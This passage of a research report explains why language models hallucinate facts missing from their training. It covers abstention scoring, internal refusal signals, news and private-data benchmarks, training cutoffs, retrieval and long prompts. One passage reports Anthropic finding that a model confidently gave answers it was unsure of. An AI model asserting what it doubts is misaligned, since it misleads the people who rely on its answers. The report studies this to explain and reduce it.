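| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% / 33% | 34% / 20% / 46% |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated how the test would score wrong answers and refusals, the safeguard improved scores under every rule. The models adjusted only partly to these rules. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was three or nine points, so they would have done better by declining every question.

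The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage caution, but not how much of today's hallucination they cause. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations.

### Signals that a question has no answer

A model may contain some information about its own ignorance that its answer does not reflect. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights. Some of their questions had no known answer, and others came with a passage that did not contain the answer, as with the employee in the five-example prompt.

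Before a model wrote anything, the researchers compared the probability of the most likely token to begin an answer with that of the most likely token to begin a refusal, such as "Unsure". The margin, again the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, predicted whether the model would answer or decline in 97.6% of cases. When an answerable question was paired with an unanswerable one, the margin was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time, so the models distinguished between them to some extent. Yet they leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, with a range from 11% for a Qwen model with nine billion weights to 41% for a Gemma model with four billion.

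Nguyen and colleagues traced the margin to a median of 5% of each model's attention heads and other components. Components in the earlier layers push towards an answer, and those in the later layers push towards refusal, often too weakly. On one unanswerable question, a Qwen model ended with a margin of 3.25, which made the start of an answer about 26 times as probable as the start of a refusal. Strengthening the components that favour refusal, even a thousandfold, hardly reduced the number of unjustified answers. A small classifier that read the activity of these components outperformed the models' own margins by 12.2 percentage points, so the models contained useful information that they did not turn into a refusal. The study did not include models of GPT-3's size.

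### Prompts that allow "I don't know"

A prompt can include refusal as a possible answer. One of OpenAI's sample prompts for GPT-3 mixed ordinary questions and answers with questions about invented people and things, each answered with a question mark. For Marlow, the employee could add an example about a rule the policy doesn't cover, with the answer "I don't know".

An example refusal in the prompt cannot raise the 5% ceiling, but it can lead the model to refuse instead of giving a wrong answer. The model still has to identify which questions to refuse. An invented word is a strong hint, but a question about an approval limit looks like thousands of others that have answers. The order and number of examples probably matter too, because GPT-3 is biased towards labels that are frequent or appear late in the prompt. Too many example refusals could lead it to decline questions it can answer.

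An instruction to decline can also make a model decline questions it could answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on 50 questions, some of which the models had no basis for answering. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini never answered when they should have declined, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. GPT-3.5 Turbo still answered when it should have declined on 6% of the questions. The test was small and used instructions rather than examples, so it gives only a rough idea of the effect of examples with "I don't know" as the answer.

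### How often current models decline

Models have become better at declining to answer, although they differ widely. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched its *AA-Omniscience* test in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. For the October 2026 version, Artificial Analysis also reports how often a model answers wrongly when it fails to give the right answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and the rate for Gemini 4 Carbon is 11%.

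Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate model, at 68%, but it guesses more often than Gemini 4 Carbon. Its net score of 46 implies that it gets about 22% of questions wrong and declines or only partly answers about 10%. When it doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one about two thirds of the time. Gemini 4 Carbon's published scores imply that it gets roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, and declines or partly answers 37%.

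These rates come from questions with public answers, and a question about an unknown firm may be easier or harder to recognise as unanswerable. Newer models also don't always decline more often. Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5.1 model declines closed-book questions less often than Mythos 5 did, and gives both more right and more wrong answers. In tests of Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

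## Tests on recent events, private material and specialist fields

The argument for an upper limit on accuracy used an invented firm. To test that limit on real questions, researchers need answers that the training text cannot have contained, and they have found them in recent news and in private code and databases. In a third group of tests, from biomedicine, the prompt includes all the source text, but the model still makes many mistakes, partly because it has to apply labels the way experts in the field do.

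### Weekly news questions

Starting in June 2022, *RealTime QA* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 each week on about 30 new multiple-choice questions from the news quizzes of CNN, USA Today and The Week. The model, text-davinci-002, was trained on text up to June 2021, so it could not have learned the answers to questions about that week's events from its training data.

GPT-3 answered each question in three ways: from stored knowledge alone, with five passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia in the prompt, and with five news articles found by a Google search. To save space, the prompt contained only each article's title, date and first two paragraphs. The table covers 1,470 questions over a year. In the middle column, "none of the above" replaced one of the options. In the last column, GPT-3 had to write an answer that matched the correct one exactly.

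| Text added to the prompt | Multiple choice | With "none of the above" | Written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9% | 34.1% | 15.3% |
| Wikipedia, 2018 | 43.9% | 35.8% | 13.3% |
| News articles | 66.5% | 58.4% | 34.6% |

The score for written answers without articles is above zero partly because about a tenth of the questions were about older facts. For example, when Microsoft retired Internet Explorer, a quiz asked what year the browser first appeared. Multiple-choice options also raise scores, since a random guess among four is right a quarter of the time and some options are easy to rule out. The Wikipedia passages made little difference because they were older than GPT-3's training text.

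In June 2022, a quiz asked which national park had evacuated visitors after historic rainfall. From stored knowledge, GPT-3 answered "Yosemite", a sensible guess. Given articles found by search, it correctly answered "Yellowstone". In July, a quiz asked which country was now "bankrupt" according to its own government. The answer was Sri Lanka, but the search returned older articles about American hotels, a gun manufacturer and other unrelated matters. GPT-3 answered "Greece" without the articles and "Venezuela" with them.

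Kasai and colleagues checked GPT-3's written answers from the first six weeks by hand. With news articles in the prompt, 52% were correct. In 34% of cases the search had failed to find the answer, and in 13% GPT-3 had misread the retrieved articles. The researchers, using Google, answered 96.7% of a sample of 300 questions correctly. Adding the current date to the question without any articles lowered GPT-3's multiple-choice accuracy from 45.8% to 39.7%, perhaps because dates that late were rare in its training text.

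*NeoQA* (2025) extended the question set to September 2024 and tested newer models, including a version of GPT-4 with a stated cutoff of December 2023. When the models were given no articles, they all became less accurate as the questions became more recent. Later questions may also have been harder, but a decline in all the models suggests that they had less stored knowledge of recent events.

### Five examples or ten search results

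Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, compared what examples and search results each contribute. Their test, FreshQA, has 500 questions in four equal groups. The answers never change in the first group, change over several years in the second, and change within a year in the third. Questions in the fourth group have a false premise, such as "When did the United Kingdom adopt the euro?", and a model has to point out the mistake.

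The researchers graded the answers by hand. Under their strict rules, they marked an answer wrong if any statement in it was false or possibly out of date. They tested PaLM, a Google base model with 540 billion weights, both with no examples and with five question-answer pairs from TriviaQA. They also tested GPT-4, both alone and with Google search results in the prompt.

| Questions | PaLM, no examples | PaLM, five examples | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with search results |
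|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer never changes | 15.9% | 54.0% | 64.3% | 94.4% |
| Answer changes over years | 11.2% | 19.2% | 4.0% | 77.6% |
| Answer changes within a year | 0.8% | 5.6% | 12.0% | 59.2% |
| False premise | 0.8% | 0.8% | 33.9% | 71.0% |
| All questions | 7.2% | 20.0% | 28.6% | 75.6% |

Five examples more than tripled PaLM's score on facts that never change. On facts that change within a year, they raised it from about 0.8% to 5.6%. Some of the gain on unchanging facts came from tidier replies, since PaLM often added stray text that the strict scoring rules penalised. Under more lenient rules, which considered only the main answer, PaLM's score rose from 31.0% to 54.0% on unchanging facts and from 2.4% to 5.6% on fast-changing ones. The earlier formula for closed-book accuracy predicts this pattern, because examples help a model produce stored answers and PaLM had stored few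 of the recent ones.

A model can still be right about a recent event by chance. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was also the latest winner when the researchers ran the test, so a model with old information could name it correctly.

GPT-4's score of 4.0% on slowly changing facts is misleading because the strict rules usually marked an answer wrong if it came with a warning that the model's knowledge ended in September 2021. GPT-4 often gave the right answer with this warning, and it scored 35.2% under the lenient rules. It also declined to answer 60% of the questions about fast-changing facts, compared with 16% for ChatGPT.

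Vu and colleagues searched Google for each question and put ten results in the prompt, sorted from oldest to newest. Five worked examples before the results showed how to reason from dated results to an answer. The same method, with fewer results, raised the score of GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) from 26.0% to 56.0%.

They then varied the number of search results and the number of examples separately for GPT-4. With five examples, increasing the search results from one to 15 raised the overall score from 61.4% to 77.6%. With ten search results, five examples were already enough to make the task clear, and increasing them to 15 lowered the score from 75.6% to 74.6%.

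### Cutoffs that differ by source

ChatGPT's stated cutoff was September 2021, yet Vu and colleagues found that it could give the date of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Developers may add newer text in later stages of training. Users have a harder time noticing when a model's knowledge is older than its stated cutoff.

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, measured it by testing which version of a text a model predicts best. They used perplexity, which is calculated from the error that pretraining reduces:

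perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ) )

Here n is the number of tokens in the text, and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model gave to each token. If a model gives every token a probability of 0.25, the perplexity is 4, and lower values mean the text is easier for the model to predict. The researchers collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most frequently edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023. They call the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia.

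Models trained on the Pile, an open collection of text from 2020, had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the same date as the Pile's copy of Wikipedia. The open RedPajama model's training text included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model was best at predicting versions from mid-2019.

Cheng and colleagues searched the training text and found two causes. New instalments of Common Crawl contain a lot of old text, so one from 2023 can include versions of Wikipedia pages from as early as 2016. Programs meant to remove duplicates also often treat two versions of a page as different documents, even when only the spacing or citation numbers differ. As a result, over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training text were older than the 2023 copy. Another model, FalconRW, was trained without wikipedia.org but still learned Wikipedia text from other sites that had copied it. It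 was best at predicting versions from about January 2020, although its web data ran to February 2023.

Deliberately repeating a source in the training data can make a model's effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its copy of Wikipedia three times, and when developers trained the same kind of model on a version without the repeats, its effective cutoff was earlier. GPT-3's training went through its own copy of Wikipedia 3.4 times, which probably had a similar effect.

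News articles rarely have this problem because newspapers seldom rewrite them. On *New York Times* articles, the models' effective cutoffs matched the end of their web data. A model may therefore answer correctly about an election held shortly before its cutoff but give an older figure for something that Wikipedia has updated many times. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, someone asks a model with a stated 2023 cutoff for tax advice and gets the 2022 rules.

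The perplexity method needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies often do not provide. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked models 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025, roughly seven for each week. They used another model to grade the answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical method to look for dates at which the average score dropped suddenly. The table shows four of the models.

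| Model | Stated cutoff | Dates of sudden drops | Average score before the first drop | Questions declined after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | November 2024 | November 2024, January 2025 | 1.67 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | February 2023, December 2024 | 1.25 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion weights) | August 2024 | February 2023, May 2024 | 1.11 | 46% |
| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2023 | 0.72 | 32% |

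The drop in Grok 4's score matched its developer's stated cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4 lost some accuracy on events from almost two years before its stated cutoff. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that its main training text may have ended in early 2023 and that Anthropic later added a smaller amount of newer text. Claude Sonnet 4 also declined to answer almost half of the questions about the period between that first drop and its stated cutoff, so caution may explain some of the drop. Another possible cause is that people keep writing about an event for years, so less text exists about events close to a cutoff.

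Asking a model for its training cutoff is unreliable. Grok 4 gave a date a year too early, and gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before its score dropped. gpt-oss-120b also declined only a third of the questions about later events, so it often answered with little basis.

### Recent facts in 2026

Newer models have later cutoffs. *Re-Search* (2026) lists January 2025 for Google's Gemma 4, July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4. These dates are approximate too. DeepSeek gives about May 2025 for its V4-Flash model, while an outside audit of the model's answers estimated July 2025.

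A fixed set of questions gets easier as training cutoffs move forward. Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, report that strong models can now answer many of the FreshQA questions without searching, because the questions stay the same and the answers often change slowly and predictably. Their own test uses questions generated by a program from recent news articles, and they plan to replace them every quarter. Each question combines facts from several articles about one event. On 200 hand-checked questions about events from November and December 2025, models without internet access answered between 3.5% and 21.5% correctly, which was 17 to 74.5 percentage points below their scores with access. In *FutureBench* (2026), six models likewise got few answers right without source text, on 1,802 questions about events between November 2024 and April 2026.

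Walters, Chen and Toni (2026), in *Retrieved but Not Read*, collected 225 facts whose values changed after 16 February 2026, the training cutoff of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. These included football players' clubs, the heads of companies, figures from financial reports and the wording of drug labels. Because these were changes to existing facts, not entirely new events, the model's weights could hold an outdated value for each one.

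GPT-5.6 Luna correctly answered 24 of 103 open questions (23.3%) from stored knowledge alone. With web search, 93.5% of the answers it gave were correct. Six configurations of open models, all given the same search results, scored between 85.8% and 95.4%. The smallest model, with eight billion weights, had the lowest score, which was still far above Luna's score without search.

The remaining errors were often outdated answers. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had to check the claim that Alex Chriss headed PayPal. It searched once, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the claim, although Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March. When models answered from the short extracts on the results page, 6.4% of their answers were outdated, compared with 1.3% when they opened a page and cited it. In a test of 50 claims about sport, Gemma 4 accepted 14 outdated claims when it had to find the right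 page itself, and none when the page was already in the prompt.

A small Qwen model, however, still accepted eight of 49 outdated claims with the page in the prompt. Walters and colleagues examined which football club the model favoured at each layer when it named a player's current club. When it answered wrongly, it at first favoured the new club in the upper layers, then switched to the old one in the last few. The page had influenced the calculation, but not enough to override the stored fact.

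### Private code and company databases

Company software contains many names that appear nowhere on the public web, including those in private programming libraries. A library is a collection of ready-made functions that programmers call by their exact names. In 2022 Daoguang Zan and colleagues built tests of how well models write code for private libraries. One set of tasks used TorchData, a library too new to be in the models' training text. For two other sets, they took existing exercises for the Python libraries pandas and NumPy and renamed the libraries and their functions, so that pandas became "Monkey" and NumPy became "BeatNum".

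Renaming a library's functions separates programming skill from knowledge of the library. A model that has learned pandas from thousands of public programs can work out which operation a task requires, but it has never seen the function's new name, and examples that use other functions do not supply it. Programmers tend to choose descriptive names, so a model has a better chance of guessing a function's name than of guessing Marlow's €750 limit. The models did better when the prompt included documentation for the functions they needed, and Zan and colleagues built a search program to find that documentation.

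BEAVER, a test from 2024, covers company databases. Peter Baile Chen and colleagues collected real questions from the logs of private data warehouses, which are large databases of an organisation's records, and paired them with correct queries in SQL, the standard database query language. General-purpose models did poorly, even when the researchers used standard prompting methods and added retrieved information to the prompt. The low scores reflect more than missing knowledge, because the tables were more complicated than those in public tests and the questions often required combining several of them. The task would therefore have been harder than public tests even with full documentation.

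A question about Marlow shows which part of the difficulty comes from missing knowledge:

```
Table PO_HDR: PO_NO, PO_DATE, CC, AMT
How much did the Leeds branch order in March? →
```

The model can probably infer that PO stands for "purchase order", CC for cost centre and AMT for amount. It has no way to determine that Leeds is cost centre 14, or whether the amounts include tax. Examples of correct queries for other branches would show how to filter by cost centre and month, but they would not include the number for Leeds.

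Models have become much better at programming since these tests, and a coding agent can now open a library's files or look up the cost centres itself.

### Biomedical text and its labels

In tests of biomedical extraction, the prompt contains the text that the model has to analyse. For example, the model lists the diseases mentioned in a sentence from a research article, or identifies how two drugs in the sentence interact. *Thinking about GPT-3 In-Context Learning for Biomedical IE?* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, McNeal and colleagues, 2022) compared the original GPT-3 with three much smaller models on eight such tasks.

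For each task, the researchers took 100 labelled sentences and fine-tuned the smaller models on all of them. A GPT-3 prompt had room for at most ten examples for finding names and five for identifying relations, so a program chose those most similar to the new sentence. To give GPT-3 a fair chance, the researchers also compared eight prompt designs for each task and pushed it towards words that occurred in the sentence. For the relation tasks, they corrected its bias towards certain labels with Zhao and colleagues' method of dividing by the "N/A" probabilities.

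The scores combine precision, the share of the model's answers that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct answers that the model finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table compares GPT-3 with RoBERTa-large, a small model pretrained on general text.

| Task | GPT-3, examples in the prompt | RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 73.0 | 84.6 |
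| Diseases, first dataset | 43.6 | 67.7 |
| Diseases, second dataset | 51.4 | 66.4 |
| Gene-related terms | 48.3 | 65.0 |
| Genes | 41.4 | 52.7 |
| Links between genes and diseases | 66.0 | 70.3 |
| Links between chemicals and proteins | 25.9 | 33.4 |
| Interactions between drugs | 16.1 | 38.4 |

GPT-3 did worse on every task, although choosing similar examples and correcting the bias helped. On a sample of the drug interaction task, using both methods raised its score from 16.9 to 26.1. With 200 and then 500 labelled sentences, GPT-3 had more examples to choose from, but it stayed equally far behind in finding diseases and fell further behind on drug interactions.

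A lack of biomedical knowledge explains little of the difference. The researchers also fine-tuned PubMedBERT, a model pretrained on biomedical articles. GPT-3 averaged 51.5 on the five name-finding tasks. PubMedBERT averaged 68.2, only one point more than RoBERTa-large, which had no such pretraining.

One of GPT-3's weaknesses was handling sentences with nothing to extract. Up to half of the sentences in the first disease dataset mention no disease, so the correct answer for them is an empty list. When the researchers removed these sentences, GPT-3's score rose from 43.6 to 59.8 and RoBERTa-large's from 67.7 to 70.4, which narrowed the gap from about 24 points to about 11.

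To find out why, they gave GPT-3 two examples, one with an empty list, and then added a third, also with an empty list. For sentences without a disease, the probability of an empty list rose from 19.4% to 49.1%. For sentences that mentioned a disease, it rose by about the same factor, from 15.8% to 40.9%. GPT-3 had become more likely to return an empty list in general, without learning when that was correct.

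When asked about drug interactions, GPT-3 too rarely answered that two drugs had no relation. One sentence lists several drugs that inhibit the same enzyme and notes that they would be "expected to behave similarly". These drugs do not interact with each other, but GPT-3 reported an interaction, apparently because of that phrase.

The remaining gap may reflect annotation rules that the models were not given. People who label such datasets usually follow written guidelines on questions such as whether to mark "severe liver damage" with or without "severe", and whether a general word like "toxicity" counts as a disease. A model that marks the wrong words gets no credit, even if it has understood the sentence. GPT-3 had a short instruction and could infer the rules only from a few examples at a time, whereas fine-tuning adjusted the smaller models to all 100. Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues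 did not test putting the guidelines in the prompt, and they left open how much of GPT-3's difficulty was specific to biomedicine. They also cite a study from the same year by Monica Agrawal and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 did well on a different set of extraction tasks with clinical text.

Later models narrowed the gap in biomedical question answering. Ateia and Kruschwitz (2023), in *Is ChatGPT a Biomedical Expert?*, entered GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in a competition with questions written by biomedical experts. Both models were competitive with the leading systems when given passages that experts had selected, even without any examples. Without the passages, they did reasonably well but fell short of the best systems. An instruction can describe such a task fairly completely, since a good answer only has to be correct, short and in the right format. For a separate task, finding medical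 procedures in Spanish clinical reports, Ateia and Kruschwitz put three labelled examples in the prompt.

Newer models can still need examples to apply labels that depend on convention, as the gains on MNLI in 2025 showed. Fine-tuning is no longer always better for specialist labels, since a small Llama model with examples in its prompt narrowly beat the best fine-tuned model at sorting software requirements. Marking the exact words that name a disease is harder than sorting whole sentences, so this result may not hold for extraction.

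## Putting the missing facts in the prompt

A model with no information about Marlow in its weights or prompt could be right about the approval limit at most 5% of the time. Adding a sentence to the prompt that gives the limit as €750 raises that maximum to nearly 100%. But GPT-3's results on biomedical text show that a model can still give wrong answers when the source is in its prompt.

### A new word and a page of text

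GPT-3 could use a fact stated only once, in the prompt. Given a definition of "Gigamuru" as a Japanese musical instrument, it wrote about a narrator who loved to play one their uncle had given them. When the prompt defined to "screeg" something as to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 formed the past tense "screeghed" and wrote about two people doing this for several minutes. The prompt supplied the words' meanings, and the weights supplied everything else, including the knowledge that people play instruments and that verbs have past tenses. Brown and colleagues tried only a handful of words and judged the sentences by eye, so their test doesn't show how reliably GPT-3 could do this.

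"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also measures this ability on reading comprehension, where a model answers questions about a passage in the prompt. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure the word overlap between the model's answer and a correct one. The last column gives the score of the best fine-tuned system at the time.

| Test | Text in the prompt | GPT-3, zero-shot | GPT-3, few-shot | Best fine-tuned |
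|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | A passage and a conversation about it | 81.5 | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | A Wikipedia paragraph, which may lack the answer | 59.5 | 69.8 | 93.0 |
| QuAC | A Wikipedia passage and a student's questions to a teacher | 41.5 | 44.3 | 74.4 |
| DROP | A passage with figures to count, compare or add | 23.6 | 36.5 | 89.1 |

CoQA answers are usually short phrases from the passage, and GPT-3 came within six points of the best system. DROP passages also contained every number GPT-3 needed, but it had to pick out several and calculate with them, and it scored less than half as high as on CoQA. Examples helped most on SQuAD 2.0 and DROP. Some of the gain on SQuAD 2.0 probably came from examples that showed what to reply when the passage did not contain the answer.

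### From the passage to the answer

Suppose that Marlow's employee pastes the relevant clause above the question:

```
Marlow expense policy, section 4. A team leader may approve purchases of up to €750 without a director's signature. A department head may approve up to €2,000.
Up to what amount can a team leader approve a purchase alone? →
```

Work on open models gives a fair idea of how a model handles such a prompt. In the early and middle layers, attention heads add information from the surrounding words to the list of numbers for "750", so that it represents the spending limit for team leaders. The list for "2,000" comes to represent the limit for department heads in the same way. Other heads add information about what the question asks for to the list at the arrow. Heads in later layers compute a query from that list. The query matches the key for "750" better than the key for "2,000",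 so these heads copy "750" forward. The last layers turn the copy into a high probability for "€750".

In 2024 Wenhao Wu and colleagues identified heads that do this copying from a distant part of the prompt and called them retrieval heads. They made up less than 5% of the attention heads in the models the researchers examined. Disabling them made the models give made-up answers even when the correct ones were in the prompt, while disabling the same number of other heads did little harm.

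This is close to the circuit that Gao and Gao found for invented labels, which matches the class of a sentence and then copies a label. With invented labels, a sentence such as "The hotel room smelled of damp" is useful only as an example of a complaint, whereas the Marlow clause contains the answer itself, and a single mention is enough.

### When the text contradicts the weights

No model has a stored value for Marlow's limit, so it has nothing that could conflict with the clause. For a football player's club or a company's chief executive, the weights may hold an older answer that conflicts with the prompt.

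In 2021 Shayne Longpre and colleagues tested this by editing passages. They took questions whose answers a model had probably learned in training and replaced the answer in the accompanying passage with another name, much as if a biography of Dante had him born in Bologna. They then compared how often the model gave the original answer with how often it gave the substitute:

memorisation ratio = p(original) / (p(original) + p(substitute))

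If a model gives the original answer to 15 questions in 100 and the substitute to 60, the ratio of original answers to the total of both is 15/75, or 20%. Longpre and colleagues found that Google's T5 models, fine-tuned to answer from passages, often ignored the edited passage, and that larger models did so more than smaller ones. Adding edited passages to the fine-tuning data reduced the problem.

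In *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable* (2022), Chenglei Si and colleagues picked questions that GPT-3 answered correctly from stored knowledge, then gave it passages that replaced the correct answer with a different one. GPT-3 gave the replacement answer about 85% of the time, far more often than a fine-tuned T5 model did.

A model should follow the text in its prompt when that text is newer than its training data, but not when the text is mistaken. Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou (2024) asked then-current models more than a thousand questions, each with a document altered to contain an error, such as a wrong drug dose. The models abandoned a correct answer learned in training for the document's false one more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false value was far from the truth, and more often when they had assigned their own answer a low probability.

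Bayes' rule leads to the same pattern. Suppose a document naming a new value is 50 times as likely to exist if that value is correct as if the old one still holds. If a model initially gives the old value 80% and the new one 20%, the document raises the new value to 93% (odds of 50 × 20 to 80). If the model starts at 99% for the old value, the new one reaches only 34% (odds of 50 to 99). Discounting surprising documents is sensible, but it also leads a model whose training ended before the change to discount true ones. This may explain some of the small Qwen model's errors about football clubs in Walters and colleagues' tests.

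The usual remedy is to tell the model to answer only from the text given or to prefer the most recent source, but neither instruction helps it judge whether the source is right.

### Retrieval, step by step

An employee who already knows which clause to paste hardly needs the model. In practice a program has to find the text, and this is called retrieval. Patrick Lewis and colleagues at Facebook gave the combination its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, in the same month that OpenAI published GPT-3. A typical system works like this:

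1. A program cuts the firm's documents into passages of a few hundred tokens and stores them in an index.
2. When a question arrives, the program uses it as a search query, or a model first rewrites it into a better one.
3. The program gives every passage a score for how well it matches the query.
4. It copies the passages with the highest scores, often between five and twenty, into the prompt above the question, ideally with their source and date.
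5. The model continues the prompt. In newer systems it can also look at the results and ask for another search.

Older search engines compute the scores in the third step by counting words. The standard formula, BM25, dates from the 1990s. For a passage D and a query Q,

score(D, Q) = Σ_w IDF(w) · f(w)·(k + 1) / (f(w) + k·(1 − b + b·|D|/L))

Here f(w) is the number of times the query word w occurs in the passage, |D| is the length of the passage, L is the average passage length, and k and b are constants, often 1.2 and 0.75. IDF(w) is ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of 10,000 passages, a word that occurs in 2,000 of them has an IDF of 1.6 and a word that occurs in 20 has an IDF of 6.2, so the rare word counts almost four times as much. Each further occurrence of a word in a passage adds less to the score.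 In a passage of average length, with k = 1.2, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, three occurrences multiply it by 1.57, and the multiplier never exceeds 2.2.

BM25 is good at finding a product code such as ZH-060. It will miss a clause about "signing off expenditure" if the employee asks about "approving purchases", because the two have no words in common. Embedding search deals with this. A neural network turns each passage into a list of a few hundred or thousand numbers, called an embedding, and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists. The program embeds the question as well and ranks passages by the cosine of the angle between the lists:

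similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Many systems run both searches and merge the results.

The accuracy of the whole system depends on the search and on the model's use of what the search finds:

accuracy = r·u + (1 − r)·c

where r is the chance that the text in the prompt contains the answer, u is the chance that the model then answers correctly, and c is its accuracy when the text does not help. In Kasai and colleagues' hand check of GPT-3's answers to news questions, r was about 65% and u about 80%. For private facts c is close to zero, and accuracy can never exceed r by much.

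### Searching a company's files

Finding the right passage gets harder as the collection grows, because more documents resemble the question. Companies rarely let researchers publish their files, so several groups have generated artificial ones. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026) provides about 500,000 invented documents of nine kinds, such as chat threads, support tickets, e-mails and meeting transcripts, with 500 questions about them. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared retrieval methods on larger and larger parts of this collection, up to 511,959 documents. BM25, an old word-counting formula, did best when the collection was large.

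The full collection has 600.8 million tokens, so even a million-token context window would hold less than 0.2% of it. But the 500 questions depend on only 722 documents in total, about 1.4 each, so the prompt can be short if a program finds the right documents for each question.

Matching on words or meaning does not show which of two documents is in force. If Marlow's 2023 policy set the limit at €500 and its 2025 policy raised it to €750, the two clauses may differ only in that figure and get the same score. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* leaves questions that ask for the latest version of a document to future work.

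Time is central to *CorporateBench* (Hamilton, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which simulates four firms over a 90-day quarter as employees hold meetings, finish tasks and change managers. The smallest firm has 12 employees and 353 documents, and the largest, a finance company, has 10,210 employees and 232,692 documents. A program first generated a database of who did what and when, and then the e-mails, agendas and minutes that mention these facts, so the documents do not contradict the database. Each firm has 750 questions, some about people and dates, some about the topics of documents, and some that combine the two. The correct answers come from the database.

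A model can try to answer these questions by searching the documents, which returns ten at a time, or by querying the underlying database directly, with at most five requests either way. A model that succeeds with the database and fails with the documents has understood the question but could not collect the facts. With five searches it can see at most 50 documents, or about one in 4,650 at the largest firm. That is plenty for a question about one meeting, but far too few for a question about every meeting of a department.

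Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) also object, in *CorpusQA*, that most tests of retrieval assume a few relevant passages contain the answer. Their questions need evidence from hundreds of documents, in collections of up to ten million tokens. If Marlow's finance director asks how many purchases last year exceeded the approver's limit, no single passage contains the number. Finding it means checking every purchase, and a program that counts rows in a database will do this better than a model reading twenty excerpts.

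### Why more text can hurt

Adding passages to the prompt raises the chance that the right one is among them, but it also gives the model more to confuse it with. The attention formula shows one way this can happen. Suppose a head gives the right passage a score of 6 and every similar but irrelevant passage a score of 4. The right passage gets 88% of the weight with one irrelevant passage in the prompt, 42% with ten, and only 7% with a hundred. Real models have many heads, and later layers can sharpen a weak signal, so accuracy falls much more slowly than this weight does.

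The position of a fact in the prompt can matter too. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave models a question with 10, 20 or 30 documents, exactly one of which contained the answer, and varied where that document appeared. The models did best when it came first or last. With 20 or more documents and the right one in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes did worse than with no documents.

Newer models handle long prompts much better, though still not equally well. *Benchmarking Information Retrieval and LLM Hallucination with RIKER*, from the commercial research firm Signal65, reports that 27 models answered more than 95% of questions correctly with 32,000 tokens in the prompt, but only three did with 200,000. Accuracy fell faster on questions that required combining several documents than on those that one document could answer. A stated context window of a million tokens is therefore a limit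 on how much text a developer can send, and a poor guide to how much of it the model will use well.

### A language from one book

Some tasks need far more than a single fact in the prompt. Kalamang is a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web, so models have had next to no chance to learn it in pretraining. In 2023 Garrett Tanzer and colleagues tested whether a model could learn to translate it from the prompt. They used a linguist's grammar of several hundred pages, a bilingual word list, and a few hundred Kalamang-English sentence pairs.

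They scored the translations with chrF, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many short sequences of characters a translation shares with a human one. The best model reached 44.7 from Kalamang into English and 45.8 in the other direction. A person who had studied the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model the whole grammar, the word list and the sentence pairs in one prompt, about 250,000 tokens, and reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as that person.

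Seth Aycock and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model relied on the grammar book's explanations, such as how a verb marks its object, or on its many sample sentences with translations. A model given only the sample sentences translated almost as well as with the whole book, and the explanations alone added little. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it seemed that a model can study a textbook and apply its rules. The results were similar for Nepali and Guarani, and a small conventional translation model fine-tuned on the sentence pairs did about as well as the large model with the book.

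The result depends partly on the measure, because chrF gives credit for the right words even if their order or endings are wrong, and sentence pairs supply words. Aycock and colleagues found that grammatical information did help in tests that depend on grammar, such as deciding which of two sentences is correct or labelling the parts of a word. In translating Kalamang, though, examples do supply missing knowledge, because each sentence pair shows what several words mean. Learning a rule from its description and then following it is harder, and a larger test from 2026 focuses on this.

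### CL-bench

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench to test whether models can learn new material from the prompt and apply it to a realistic job. They call this context learning and distinguish it from picking up a task's pattern from examples. Experts wrote 500 contexts, each a document or collection of documents, and 1,899 tasks based on them. Each context and its tasks took about 20 hours to write.

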